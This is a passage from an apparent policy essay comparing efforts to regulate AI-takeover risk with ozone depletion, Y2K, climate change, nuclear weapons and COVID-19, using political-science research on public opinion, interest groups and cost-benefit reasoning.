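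*Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) found that big changes in policy often came with a change in the "policy image", the way people generally understand a subject. This is a reason to think that reframing matters. Americans in the 1950s mostly saw nuclear power as progress. Critics later persuaded many of them to see it as a danger, and took their case to courts and state governments that the industry did not control. After 1978, American utilities ordered no new reactors for about three decades, though rising construction costs also had a lot to do with this. The June 2026 order against Anthropic shows that policy can change suddenly without any obvious change in the public's image of AI, though officials' own image may have changed.

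Public support is often not enough when organised interests are on the other side. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared 1,779 proposed American policies between 1981 and 2002 with what the public, richer people and interest groups wanted. Policies that 80% of the public favoured passed only about 43% of the time. Policies had about a 16% chance of passing when major interest groups strongly opposed them, and 47% when those groups strongly favoured them. Once Gilens and Page accounted for the views of richer people and interest groups, those of average citizens seemed to make almost no difference.

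Other researchers dispute how much more influence the rich have over policy than the middle class. The two groups agreed on about nine in ten of the policies studied, which makes it difficult to tell whose views mattered, and when they disagreed the rich got their way only slightly more often. Paul Burstein's 2003 review of earlier studies concluded that public opinion substantially affects policy even when interest groups are active, and affects it more when voters consider the issue important. This is a problem for people who want rules on AI, because few voters consider AI a high priority. According to *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, supporters of the industry have also set up several well-funded political groups to elect legislators who will avoid such rules.

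Pielke also cites Burstein's finding that Congress did what the public wanted in only about half of the cases he examined, but that opinion had much more influence when people opposed a proposed law than when they supported it. AI politics has fit this pattern so far. Opponents of data centres won almost every local vote in November 2026, and the Senate overwhelmingly rejected a ban on state AI laws in 2025, while no federal law to control the most advanced AI has passed. On this evidence, campaigners should find it easier to defend existing rules on AI than to get Congress to write new ones.

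### How AI compares

The five cases differ in how hard they were to solve, and AI has some of the worst features of each.

| Danger | Cost of acting | Who had to act | Visibility of the harm | Time available | Could people survive the first disaster? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone depletion | Low | A few large producers and their governments | High after 1985 | Decades | Yes |
| Year-2000 fault | Moderate | Each organisation, mostly for itself | Easy to show in a test | A known deadline | Yes |
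| Climate change | High | Nearly every country | Gradual, clearer each decade | Decades | Yes, in most places |
| Nuclear weapons | A loss of military power | At first two rivals | Very high after Hiroshima | Unknown | Perhaps not, in a full-scale war |
| COVID-19 | Very high but temporary | Each government and household | High within weeks | Weeks | Yes |
| AI takeover | Low for company safety work, perhaps very high for a halt | A few companies and two main governments | Low outside the companies | Unknown, perhaps a few years | Probably not |

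The most encouraging similarity between AI and CFCs is the small number of actors. DuPont made nearly a quarter of the world's CFCs, and a handful of companies dominate the most advanced AI. A deal on AI could start with far fewer countries than a deal on the climate. But DuPont had another product to sell, and AI companies have nothing else to offer investors that is obviously worth as much as superintelligence. Some AI companies might still support rules if they expected to comply more easily than their rivals. The suspicion that Amodei wants regulation for that reason is not a strong argument against the regulation, because DuPont's motives were also largely commercial and the ozone layer is recovering.

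The cost of acting on AI is harder to compare, because it depends on how dangerous AI is. American agencies typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million. At $10 million per death, reducing the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would be worth about $34 trillion to the United States, counting only its 340 million current residents. Suppose a slowdown cost the country 1% of its income each year for ten years, or about $3 trillion in total. Reducing the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would be enough to justify that cost.

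For someone who accepts Greenblatt's or Lifland's estimates, slowing AI down therefore looks even more obviously worthwhile than saving the ozone layer, even if they don't care about foreigners or future generations. The loss from a slowdown could be much larger than $3 trillion, since AI might soon cure diseases or greatly speed up economic growth, but it would have to be very large to change this conclusion. People are mostly unpersuaded because they don't believe the risk estimates. Officials in 1987 could calculate skin cancer deaths from the known effects of ultraviolet light, but nobody has comparable data on AI takeover.

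This is a reason to think some people's beliefs do have to change a lot. A president who puts the risk of extinction at one in a million sees almost nothing to gain from a slowdown. If she raised her estimate to 5%, she would have a stronger selfish reason for a treaty than Reagan had. She might do so after reading a report, without changing how she thinks about AI, but it seems more likely that she would first have to take seriously the idea that a machine could be a rival.

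COVID-19 is the most hopeful precedent for a fast response but also the least reliable. People reacted because they could see others dying in hospitals, and an AI takeover might leave no time between the first deaths and the loss of control. Smaller incidents could serve as the warning instead, as the Hugging Face attack partly has, but people would have to infer the larger danger from them.

### Cases people choose to remember

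Ozone may be a poor guide to other dangers, though campaigners like to cite it because it went well. In the subtitle of *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, DeSombre (2000) calls the treaty's history "Particularly Remarkable, and Remarkably Particular". Other examples would give different impressions. Doctors warned about leaded petrol in the 1920s, and the last country to sell it for cars stopped in 2021. In 1974, leading biologists asked their colleagues to pause some genetic engineering experiments, and most did so, with little public pressure, until scientists agreed on safety rules. Someone who compared AI with lead would expect decades of delay, while someone who compared it with genetic engineering might think a few meetings would be enough.

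Even the success or failure of the five cases is debatable. The freeze movement didn't get a freeze, but it perhaps counts as a success if the test is whether the superpowers later destroyed weapons. Five cases are also too few to separate five explanations. Ozone depletion was cheap to fix, involved few producers and had a frightening image, so we can't tell from its history how far the treaty would have got without one of these advantages.

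A fairer test would start from old warnings instead of famous outcomes. Researchers could take every large danger that a body such as the American National Academy of Sciences described in the 1970s, including those since forgotten, and record what the public thought, what governments did and how much it cost. They could then measure how often a serious warning led to serious action within five years, though there may be less time than that to act on AI.
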